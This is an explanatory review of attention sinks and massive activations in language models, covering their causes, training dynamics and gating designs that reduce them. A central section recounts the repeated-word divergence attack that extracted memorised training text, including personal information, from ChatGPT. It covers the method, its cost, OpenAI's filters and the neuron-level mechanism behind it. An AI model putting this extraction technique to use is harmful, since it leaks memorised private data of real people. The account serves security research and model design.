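Giving the first key the position-encoding rotation for a different position hardly changed the sinks in Llama 2 7B and did not substantially reduce them in any of the five models tested. But when Kiya and colleagues made the 16th token attend only to itself, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from below 1% to between 47% and 84% in four models. In Mistral-7B it rose only from 4% to 15%.

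Li and colleagues produced new sinks in the same way in Llama 2 7B, but they attribute sinks to differences in variance. An average of several value vectors varies less than a single one, just as the average of ten dice varies less than one die. The first token's output is not an average, so it stands out, and the feed-forward neurons respond to it. To test this, they magnified the difference between the attention output of a token at another position and the average output, and that token became a sink. Enlarging its whole output by the same factor did not turn it into a sink.

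Kiya and colleagues instead emphasise that the first token's output is unmixed, meaning it contains only one value vector. The two explanations overlap, but the magnification experiment favours Li and colleagues' explanation. The token they magnified still mixed information from earlier positions, so an unmixed output can't be the only way to start a sink.

Neither explanation covers every case. When Kiya and colleagues moved the beginning-of-sequence token to the 16th position, it formed a sink there in all three models they tested, although it could attend to the 15 tokens before it. In Mistral-7B, 64% of heads had a sink at the 16th position and only 17% at the first. Some models have apparently learned to respond to that token. Training data can also move the sink. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training sample, the main sink formed at the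 second position.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, and sinks appear in the next layer. The learned scaling factors of the normalisation step magnify the first token more than the others, and the feed-forward weights then amplify this difference. Other studies find the same pattern, but not always in a single layer. Sun and colleagues identify two amplifying steps in Qwen2.5 7B, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene at several layers to remove the compression completely in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M.

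### Do sinks need massive activations?

Sun and colleagues found that sinks can exist without massive activations, although the experiment on Llama 3 8B suggests otherwise. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
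| Second normalisation after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training error counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Heads with 8 numbers per key instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The models in the second and third rows still use the first token as a sink, but with much smaller activations. Normalising the output of each step limits how much it can add to the hidden state, so no coordinate grows as large. The bounded function acts on each coordinate separately, so a large value in one can't shrink the others. These models form sinks through some other mechanism. In the fourth row, the massive activations are ten times as large as normal, and most of the sinks are gone.

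Sun and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and massive activations occur together because of the pre-norm design, not because either requires the other. This is compatible with the result for Llama 3 8B, where removing massive activations destroyed the sinks, because that model had already learned to build its sinks from them. A model trained without massive activations can learn a different method. Gu and colleagues had seen a hint of this in models that normalise after each step, which still had sinks although their hidden states did not carry massive activations from layer to layer.

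The last row suggests that heads need keys with enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. With only eight dimensions per key, very few heads formed a sink, though massive activations also shrank and the model became worse overall.

The fourth row conflicts with the over-mixing theory. A model trained only on predictions far into a text lost most of its sinks with no change in perplexity, though it should need them most if sinks protect long texts from blurring. When training also included predictions early in the text, extending the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the share of sink heads only from 42% to 46%. Barbero and colleagues saw a much stronger effect of length, but their models were far smaller, and their weakest sinks came from samples of 128 tokens, shorter than any that Sun and colleagues tried.

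Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks mainly help with short-range predictions. A head that specialises in nearby words can attend to the first token instead of distant words. They also found that sinks largely vanish if each head has a gate that can reduce its output according to the current hidden state. This supports the view that a sink substitutes for an off switch. Over-mixing may still be one reason to switch heads off, but these results make it unlikely to be the main one.

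### How massive activations grow during training

One account reverses the usual explanation and treats the attention sink as a cause. During training, gradients flow back along the same connections that attention uses, so if hundreds of later tokens attend to the first one, it collects gradients from all of them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found that gradients concentrated on the first token in every model it examined, mostly in the gradients for values and keys.

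A massive activation reduces these gradients because normalisation divides by the size of the hidden state, on the way back as well as on the way forward:

```
gradient before normalisation ≤ G × gradient after normalisation / rms(x)
```

G is the largest learned scaling factor, and rms(x) is the root mean square of the hidden state's coordinates. Making the hidden state ten times as large reduces the limit on the gradient to a tenth of its previous value. On this account, the massive activation relieves a training problem that the sink creates.

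When the researchers weakened the gradients that reach the sink through its values, massive activations shrank but sinks remained. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gates on the attention output also reduce the gradients and massive activations in Pythia-410M, but this is weaker evidence because the gates reduced the sinks too.

The two orders of events can both be right. When a trained pre-norm model reads a text, the massive activation forms first and the sink follows in later layers. During training, a weak sink could form first and favour the growth of a massive activation, which then strengthens the sink. Saved versions of Pythia do not show which came first in training, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw both emerge at around step 1,000.

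*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) examined what determines the size of these values. It confirmed that the gradient is inversely proportional to rms(x), and that the size of the whole hidden state matters rather than any single coordinate. But the gradient formula sets only a minimum size, so it does not explain why the values stop growing.

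Their answer is weight decay, which can also shrink the embeddings of unused tokens. They took a model with 51 million parameters near the point where its activations were largest and continued its training in two ways. Without weight decay, the typical activation kept growing. With weight decay and an otherwise constant learning rate, it fell by 11%. Across runs with different amounts of decay, the peak of the massive activation fit a simple balance. If the push to grow weakens in proportion to the size m already reached, and decay of strength λ pulls back in proportion to m, growth stops when

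```
c / m = λ × m,   so   m = √(c / λ)
```

where c is a constant. Four times as much weight decay therefore halves the peak. McClendon and colleagues chose the form of the left-hand side to match their measurements, so the formula describes the pattern but doesn't explain why the push weakens. Sun and colleagues' much larger models point the same way. Without weight decay, their largest activation reached 12,275 instead of 3,818, while the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 34%.

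After its peak, the massive activation declines, even though the weights that produce it keep growing with the normal level of weight decay. The balance does not describe this decline, and McClendon and colleagues could not establish its cause.

Chance determines which coordinates carry massive activations. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their top three coordinates. In the standard run, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the first token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end, as most of the other large coordinates shrank.

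The leading coordinates also compensate for one another. At step 16,000, removing one of them lowered the attention on the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Blocking a single coordinate is therefore unlikely to remove a sink at that stage. It is still unknown why some large coordinates persist while others fade, because the forces that training exerts on the two groups overlap.

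## Why does a long run of one repeated word make a model diverge?

A long run of one repeated word can make a model diverge because the model processes the copies like the first token of a text, which turns them into attention sinks. Yona and colleagues traced this process in four open models. This process explains why a model stops following its instructions, but not why ChatGPT sometimes went on to output text memorised from its training data.

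### Training data from ChatGPT

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to keep repeating a single word. It usually repeated the word several hundred times and then switched to other text. Much of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction matched web pages word for word.

To find the matches, the researchers combined four public training collections into nine terabytes of text. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched this text. With $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters long. The passages included poems, program code and website terms of service. In a check of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

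These figures are probably too low, because the nine terabytes did not include all of OpenAI's training data. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found memorised text in 150 of them, while the automatic check had found it in only 70.

Earlier methods had made ChatGPT seem much less likely to reveal memorised text. When the researchers asked it to copy random scraps of web text and continue, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to memorised passages. Making the model diverge raised that rate about 150-fold.

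The most effective repeated words produced over 100 times as much memorised text as the least effective, and every word that worked was a single token. Nasr and colleagues measured the probability of another repeat in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model whose token probabilities were available. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, that probability dropped rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. Divergence is therefore almost the opposite of a repetition loop, in which a model keeps repeating itself.

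Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and published their findings 90 days later. ChatGPT then began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI's written usage policies contained no such rule, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. OpenAI also blocked prompts with many copies of one token. After a report from two Dropbox engineers, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, it extended the block to repeated phrases in January 2024 and added a time limit for long requests. These measures stop certain requests from reaching the model or running for too long, but they don't change how the model processes repetition.

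### Why a run looks like a first token

In the models that Yona and colleagues studied, the rotation that marks a token's position changes only the queries and keys, not the values. If a text consists of one token repeated n times, every position in the first layer therefore has the same value vector v. The attention weights a_1 to a_n sum to one, so the head's output before its final matrix is

```
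a_1 × v + a_2 × v + … + a_n × v = v
```

A text with only one copy gives the same result, because a lone token's attention weight on itself must be 1. The first layer's output therefore doesn't show whether the text has one copy or a thousand.

Gu and colleagues prove that the copies remain identical in every later layer. If the first copy has a massive activation, so do all the others, and they split the attention among them. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token was over 90% for ordinary text and zero for a text of identical tokens.

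GPT-2 XL still had a sink in 62% of heads. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so copies of the same word already differ when they enter the first layer. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions, the sink moved to the fifth token. Repetition should be less likely to disrupt a model with learned position vectors, but most recent models encode position by rotation instead.

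Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, offer a simple way to calculate what makes the first token stand out. Suppose all value vectors have a length of 1, and the dot product of any two different ones is c on average. The expected squared length of the attention output is then

```
c + (1 − c) × (a_1² + … + a_n²)
```

The first token has only one weight, a_1 = 1, so its output has length 1. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over ten different tokens and c is 0.3, the squared length is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, so the length is 0.61. If the ten tokens are all copies of one word, c is 1 and the length is 1 again. In real models, the output also gets shorter on ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average length of the first layer's attention output falls from 0.87 for the first token to 0.59 for the token 64 places later.

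Llama 2 seems to amplify this difference between first and later tokens. Yona and colleagues found that in the model's first attention layer, a token's query and key are nearly at right angles, so each token attends more strongly to different tokens than to itself. But the first token can attend only to itself, and a token deep inside a long run has few different tokens to attend to. After this layer, a single neuron can perfectly separate first tokens from later ones.

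### How many repeats does it take?

A real prompt does not start with the repeated word. It usually has a beginning-of-sequence token and an instruction first, and these keep the copies from being exactly identical. Yona and colleagues prove that this difference disappears as the run grows. Let S_n be a text with k fixed tokens followed by n copies of a token x, and let S* be a text that contains only x. If T gives the model's hidden state for the last token of a text, then

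```
‖T(S_n) − T(S*)‖ → 0   as n → ∞
```

The proof starts with a model that has one layer. There, the attention outputs for the two texts differ by at most

```
2 × r × k × exp(δ) / n
```

where r is the length of the longest value vector and δ is a constant that reflects how far attention scores can differ. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit.

The reason is that softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a large enough number of low-scoring tokens will eventually outweigh a few high-scoring ones. If each of the k earlier tokens scores s points higher than a copy of the repeated token, together they receive

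```
k × exp(s) / (k × exp(s) + n)
```

of the attention. Take five earlier tokens that each score 3 points higher. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, they count as much as 100.4 copies:

| Copies of the repeated token | Attention on the five earlier tokens | Attention on the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99% |

If the five tokens are the user's instruction, that instruction has almost no influence on this head after 10,000 copies of the word. In the limit, the model predicts what would follow if the repeated word were the entire text. After a very long run of "cat", it would continue as though a new document had just opened with that word, so the output could be almost anything.

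The published proof extends the result to several layers by comparing only the last copy with the lone token. But the last copy also attends to earlier copies, which are less similar to the lone token. The conclusion still holds if attention scores stay within fixed bounds, because the copies that differ noticeably from the lone token make up a smaller share of the run as it grows.

The theorem does not determine how many copies a particular model needs, and a model can only process a limited amount of text. Yona and colleagues therefore tested Llama 2 with a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The output of the first attention layer clearly approached the output for the word alone.

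In later layers, dilution alone would often be too slow. If the beginning-of-sequence token's attention score is 10 points higher than each copy's, it receives as much attention as 22,026 copies combined, and would still receive 96% of the attention after 1,000 copies. The copies can draw attention away from it much sooner if they become sinks themselves.

### Sink neurons

Yona and colleagues use the term "sink neurons" for neurons that help create the first token's massive activation, such as neuron 7890 in Llama 2 7B. To find them, they ranked neurons by how much each added to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token. They then set the top candidates to zero and checked whether this also affected repeated tokens.

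For Llama 2, the researchers repeated each of several tokens 1,200 times. The hidden states of some repeated tokens grew to about the same length as that of the beginning-of-sequence token. When the researchers switched off the sink neurons, both kinds of hidden state became much shorter. In the middle layers, copies of "the" also received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

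The ablation is good evidence that the same neurons respond to first tokens and to repetition, and it gave similar results in the other three models:

| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | Third | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | Second | 7890 and 10411 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | Second | 7310 and 8572 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | Second | 198 and 2427 |

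Llama 3 needed almost nine times as many repeats as Llama 1. This is consistent with the theorem, because the number of repeats needed depends on how strongly each model attends to the earlier tokens. Yona and colleagues did not establish what caused the difference.

When hundreds of copies of the word become sinks, heads that should read the instruction may attend to them instead and, as with any sink, pass on very little. This probably contributes to the divergence, but the ablation does not test it directly because it measured the size of hidden states rather than the model's output.

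The account explains why one-token words worked so much better on ChatGPT. In a run of a two-token word, attention mixes two different value vectors, so its output does not converge to that of a lone token. In the calculation above, an even mixture of two tokens has a length of 0.81, between the 0.61 of ordinary text and the 1 of a first token. However, Yona and colleagues also created false sinks with certain combinations of different tokens, so exact repetition is not required.

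### A patch for one neuron

Yona and colleagues also designed a repair that changes a single neuron. In Llama 2, it works as follows:

1. While the model reads the prompt, record the value of neuron 7890 at the second token, which is normally not a sink.
2. Give the neuron this value at every later position in the prompt.
3. Use the same value for each new token that the model writes.

The first token keeps its own value, so the normal sink remains. This is much safer than switching the neuron off everywhere, which would also weaken the sink the model relies on. The table shows how the patch changed three models' scores, in percentage points, on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

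| Test | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which seems fair for the Llama models, apart from Llama 1's drop on TruthfulQA. But Mistral did slightly worse on every test. This may be because full stops and line breaks sometimes become sinks in ordinary text, and the patch would prevent that too.

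The evidence that the patch stops divergence is weaker, because it consists of example outputs rather than a success rate over many words and prompts. The patch also leaves the first attention layer unchanged, so a very long run should still dilute the instruction even if it no longer creates sinks. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their patch does not remove this underlying weakness.

### Words and models that do not fit

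Some words did not create a sink in these experiments. In Llama 2, 1,200 copies of "Another", "bit" or "dust" left the hidden states at a normal size. Yet Sun and colleagues found that almost every token in this model's vocabulary triggers the massive activation when it comes first. If these three do too, the theorem implies that a long enough run of any one of them would also trigger it.

The runs may have been too short. If five earlier tokens each score 6 points higher than the repeated one, instead of 3, they still receive 63% of the attention after 1,200 copies. Yona and colleagues suspect that other factors are involved but do not identify them.

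Models also differ in how they recognise the first token. Yona and colleagues observed the preference for attending to other tokens only in Llama 2. Peng and colleagues removed the beginning-of-sequence token in newer Llama models, so that an ordinary word came first. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 94% to 89%, and it hardly changed from the third layer onwards. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the share fell from 87% to 2%.

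Sinks in this Mistral model evidently depend on the special token rather than the first position, so a run that resembles an ordinary first word should not create many of them. But Yona and colleagues created sinks in Mistral 7B v0.1 with 1,200 repeats. The two versions may have learned different mechanisms.

Peng and colleagues also tested very short runs by removing the beginning-of-sequence token and starting each text with eight copies of its first word instead of one. The prediction error on the rest of the text rose from 2.79 to 2.90 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 3.32 to 3.66 in Llama 3.2 1B, and only from 2.39 to 2.44 in Mistral. Eight copies can matter here because nothing comes before them, so they are identical from the start without any dilution. The smaller effect in Mistral fits its reliance on the beginning-of-sequence token.

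### Do newer models still diverge?

The four models in the main study date from 2023 and 2024, and much less is known about the mechanism in later ones. Chroma, a company that sells a database for AI applications, tested a larger and newer group in July 2025. Each model had to copy a run of 25 to 10,000 words in which one word differed from the rest. All of them became less accurate as the run grew longer, and several wrote text that had nothing to do with the task:

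| Model | Unusual behaviour | Length at which it typically began |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Words that were not in the input | 500 to 750 words |
| Claude Opus 4 | Comments on the text, with refusals in 2.89% of attempts | 2,500 words |
| GPT-4.1 | Refusals in 2.55% of attempts | 2,500 words |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated text | 5,000 words |

Qwen3-8B once interrupted its output to write that it needed a break and might go to the beach, and then repeated this many times. In a run of "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro produced part of what looks like a web address for a news story about Orange County, California. These outputs resemble the divergence of 2023, but Chroma did not examine the models' internal activity. A model could also fail by losing count, and refusals may reflect post-training. Some of the test phrases, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", contained several words, so the theorem for a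 single repeated token does not cover them.

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, examined the internals of some newer open models, but used at most 30 copies of a word. When the model had to continue the run directly, another copy became more likely as the run grew, and the probability levelled off at about 20 copies. When a new sentence followed the run, the probability that the model would use the repeated word in that sentence rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 22% after three copies and dropped to 6.5% after 30.

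Wang also found that as the run grew, it received more attention as a whole, while each copy received less. This resembles a growing group of sinks, but Wang does not claim that the mechanism is the same. Ordinary dilution would produce the same pattern without any sink neurons. In the earlier example, going from 10 to 30 copies raises the run's share of attention from 9% to 23% and lowers each copy's share from 0.91% to 0.77%. Researchers would have to find the neurons and switch them off to show that the circuit exists in these models.

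### From a false sink to memorised text

Before anyone had found the sink neurons, Nasr and colleagues suggested that repetition might act like the special token that separates documents in training data. Developers often pack unrelated documents into one training sample, so a model learns to ignore everything before this token. If a long run of one word had the same effect, the model would ignore the conversation and start a new document.

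In a test of this idea on Llama 1 7B, the last layer's queries quickly became more similar to the beginning-of-sequence token's query as the run grew, which did not happen with ordinary text. This fits the later findings about false sinks. But the model produced no memorised training data when it diverged, so such a reset is not enough to cause a leak.

ChatGPT had memorised text that it could leak. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which behaves more like a base model, completed 75%. Post-training had apparently made ChatGPT less likely to continue such passages but had not erased them. If ChatGPT returned to base-model behaviour, it would therefore be likely to leak some memorised text.

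However, that cannot easily explain the size of the leak. While diverging, ChatGPT produced memorised text at about three times the Instruct model's rate, which was at least 0.85% of tokens. If divergence only undid post-training, the two rates should be similar. The comparison is imperfect because the models received different prompts and may have been trained differently. Nasr and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which would increase memorisation but would not explain why repetition reveals it so well.

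*Retracing the Past* (2025) proposes uncertainty as the missing step between repetition and divergence, because a model is more likely to fall back on memorised text when it is uncertain. This is plausible for a model that has lost its instruction, but it does not show that false sinks cause the uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues leave the question open. In their example of a possible leak, Pythia 12B wrote about 3D printing after 50 copies of a short word. The passage resembles a web page in the model's training data, but the wording differs, so it would not count as memorised under the 50-token rule. Pythia would still suit a proper test because its weights and training data are public. Researchers could patch its sink neurons and measure whether long runs then produced less memorised text.

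## Can models be built without attention sinks, and would that help?

Developers can build models that hardly use attention sinks by giving each attention head another way to contribute nothing. The most successful design puts a gate on each head's output. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it cut attention on the first token from 47% to 5%, and the model also predicted text slightly better. But most of the measured benefits do not depend on removing the sink, and there is little evidence that such a design stops a model from diverging on a repeated word.

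### Changing the softmax

In a 2023 blog post, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax's denominator, so that a head's weights no longer have to sum to one:

```
weight(j) = exp(s_j) / [1 + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)]
```

Here s_j is the score of token j. If every score is far below zero, the 1 dominates the denominator and all the weights approach zero.

The gpt-oss models instead use the learned number mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls a bias. With b as that number, the formula becomes

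```
weight(j) = exp(s_j) / [exp(b) + exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n)]
```

Miller's version is the special case b = 0. Both formulas work as if there were an extra token with a fixed score and a value of zero.

The earlier example of "The dog barked" shows the difference. All three words are irrelevant to the head, and their values are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3).

| Formula | Score of each word | Weight of each word | Head's output |
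|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0 | 0.333 | (2, 2) |
| Ordinary softmax | −5 | 0.333 | (2, 2) |
| Miller | 0 | 0.25 | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Miller | −5 | 0.0066 | (0.04, 0.04) |
| Learned bias, b = 5 | 0 | 0.0066 | (0.04, 0.04) |

Lowering all the scores equally has no effect under the ordinary softmax but brings the head's output close to zero under Miller's. With the learned bias, the output is close to zero even when the scores are 0. An apostrophe with a score of 10 would still get 99% of the weight.

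The learned bias does not eliminate sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b still has massive activations and sinks at the first token, particularly in the middle layers. The sinks come and go from layer to layer, probably because every other layer can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which usually don't include the first.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes an attention design from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports a test of the same kind of bias. The bias absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. MiniMax left the bias out of its final design because of this mixed result and because it added parameters and complexity.

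Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suspect that gpt-oss keeps its sinks because the bias has no value vector, so it can't add a constant to a head's output as the first token can. But in Gu and colleagues' small models, an extra learned key replaced the first token as a sink even though its value vector was zero. A more important difference may be that the bias b is the same for every query, while a learned key's score depends on the query and can rise when the head has no relevant token to attend to.

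### Adding a learned key and value

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested a design with both a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ in each head:

```
s′     = q · k′ / √d
output = [exp(s_1) × v_1 + … + exp(s_n) × v_n + exp(s′) × v′]
         / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n) + exp(s′)]
```

The idea came from an experiment on trained models. When the researchers set the massive activations of Llama 2 13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they instead set each one to its average over 100 sample texts, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model evidently needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the text, so they act as constants that a model could learn directly.

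The researchers then trained three versions of GPT-2: a standard model, one with a special sink token at the start, and one with the learned keys and values. All three performed equally well, but only the last had no massive activations. The comparison does not show what happened to attention on the first token, though Gu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the extra keys would have received much of it.

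### Gating the output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax unchanged and multiplied its result by a gate:

```
g            = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))
gated output = g × output
```

Here x is the current token's normalised hidden state, w is a learned vector, and the gate g lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, the three words keep their weights of 1/3 and the head still computes (2, 2). But if w · x is −5, g is 0.0067 and the gated output is only (0.013, 0.013), so the head no longer needs a sink to keep its output small.

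Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants, including several in a 15-billion-parameter model that uses about 2.5 billion parameters for each token. The table shows the average attention on the first token, the largest activation (averaged over layers) and the perplexity.

| Gate | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each coordinate of each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
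| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Applied to the values before mixing | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

In the last row, a gate that can close no more than halfway leaves the sink almost intact, which is good evidence that sinks substitute for an off switch.

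Better prediction depends much less on removing the sink. The shared gate achieved 85% of the best version's improvement in perplexity, even though 30% of attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to added flexibility. Without a gate, a head applies one matrix to each token's hidden state to get its value, then a second matrix to produce the output, and two matrices in a row can do no more than a single matrix. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions. Normalising each head's output adds some of the same flexibility, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate.

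Extra parameters are not the main reason for the gain either. The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding 400 million in additional feed-forward networks lowered perplexity only to 5.964. The gates slowed the model by less than 2%.

The effect on sinks may depend on scale. Sun and colleagues confirmed it in models with 7 billion parameters, but *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* could not reproduce it in models with about one million. The results from the larger models are better evidence for practical use.

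### Training stability and long texts

Gates make training more stable. Qiu and colleagues trained a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters at two learning rates. Doubling the rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without gates, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with them. In longer runs at the higher rate, training failed without gates and reached a perplexity of 7.08 with them.

The reduction in massive activations probably explains this better than the loss of the sink. Adding a second normalisation after each attention and feed-forward step also allowed the 48-layer model to train at the higher learning rate, with a perplexity of 7.41. In Sun and colleagues' models, the same change shrank massive activations but barely changed the sinks. Qiu and colleagues suggest that very large values cause rounding errors in the 16-bit numbers used for training.

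The results on long texts are more striking. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their context to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that adjusts the rotations that encode token positions. They tested both versions on RULER, a benchmark that measures how well models find and use information in long texts.

| Version | Text length | Score without gates | Score with gates |
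|---|---|---|---|
| Before stretching | 32,000 tokens | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| After stretching | 32,000 tokens | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| After stretching | 64,000 tokens | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| After stretching | 128,000 tokens | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before stretching, the two models performed almost equally well, so sinks do not seem to harm a model at lengths it was trained for. The gated model handled the change itself far better. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the new rotations disturb the scores that ordinary models use to form sinks, while gates are less affected because they depend on the hidden state.

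### Keeping the sink but shrinking the activations

In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, the method that shrank massive activations but left the sinks in place is called V-scale. It rescales each value vector before the head mixes them:

```
v_new = v × ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)
```

C is a positive number that each head learns. If C is 1, a sink's value of (0.1, 0) keeps 1% of its length, while a word's value of (3, 3) keeps 95%. Gradients that flow back through the short value shrink too. A control model with only the gradients changed also had much smaller massive activations.

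V-scale also made a one-billion-parameter model better at finding the right item among several similar ones in a long text. Accuracy rose from 48% to 62% at 8,192 tokens, four times the model's original limit. Results on harder searches for a single item were mixed. A model can therefore improve at some long-text tasks while keeping its sinks, so the gated models' advantage on RULER may not come from removing them.

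### Quantization

Massive activations cause their most obvious practical problems in quantization, which saves memory and computation by storing numbers with fewer bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If these cover a range from −1,000 to 1,000, neighbouring levels are 7.8 apart and 0.5 rounds to zero. If the range is only −20 to 20, the levels are 0.16 apart and 0.5 becomes 0.47.

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, traced such extreme values to attention heads learning to leave the hidden state unchanged. To push the unwanted weights close to zero, a head needs very large differences between its scores. Softmax weights never reach exactly zero, so training keeps increasing those differences.

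They tried a gate with one number per head, much like the later design by Qiu and colleagues, and a "clipped" softmax:

```
weight_new = clip((ζ − γ) × weight + γ, 0, 1)
```

The clip function replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head could therefore produce zero output by spreading its attention evenly over 50 tokens, since each weight would be 0.02. The best γ depends on the length of the text, because the average weight falls as the number of tokens grows.

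The table shows perplexity before and after quantization to 8 bits. BERT is an older Google model that fills in missing words, and OPT is a family of models from Meta.

| Model | Attention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT | Gated | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Ordinary | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 37.20 |
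| OPT, 125 million parameters | Gated | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Ordinary | 12.13 | 990 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Gated | 12.21 | 29.95 |

Gates helped every model, though perplexity still more than doubled in the largest one. The clipped softmax worked very well in BERT but made OPT worse. It lowered OPT's largest activation from 340 to 63, but the remaining outliers stood out more from the other values. Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why.

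Better software can also avoid much of the accuracy loss from quantization without removing sinks. When the software used one fixed range for all inputs, the ordinary model in the V-scale study lost nearly all its ability to find items in a text, while the V-scale model kept much of it. Choosing a new range for each token kept both models close to their original accuracy.

OpenAI compresses most of gpt-oss's weights to about four bits each, but this is weak evidence about the benefits of the learned bias, because massive activations occur in the hidden states, not the weights.

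### Which released models use these designs?

Besides the two gpt-oss models, at least two model families use gates. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has them, according to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*. So does Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary instead of storing a key and value for every token. Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores for texts of up to a million tokens but doesn't measure sinks, so it is unclear how far this combination removes them.

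Developers can't simply delete the sinks from a finished model, as the experiment on Llama 2 13B shows, but they can weaken them. Shi and colleagues did this by masking some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most, just before the attention step. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised the MMLU score from 53.8% to 54.3% without further training. They conclude that moderately weakening sinks works better than eliminating them, at least in models that already depend on them.

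### Would this stop divergence on repeated words?

A model that doesn't rely on massive activations should be less prone to the false sinks that a long run of one word can create, but the run would still dilute attention to the instruction.

In the earlier example, five instruction tokens each score 3 points higher than each of 1,000 copies of a word. With an ordinary softmax, the instruction gets 9.1% of the attention. If the copies score 0, a learned bias of 5 lowers this to 8.0%. A gate leaves it at 9.1% because it scales the contributions of the instruction and the copies by the same factor.

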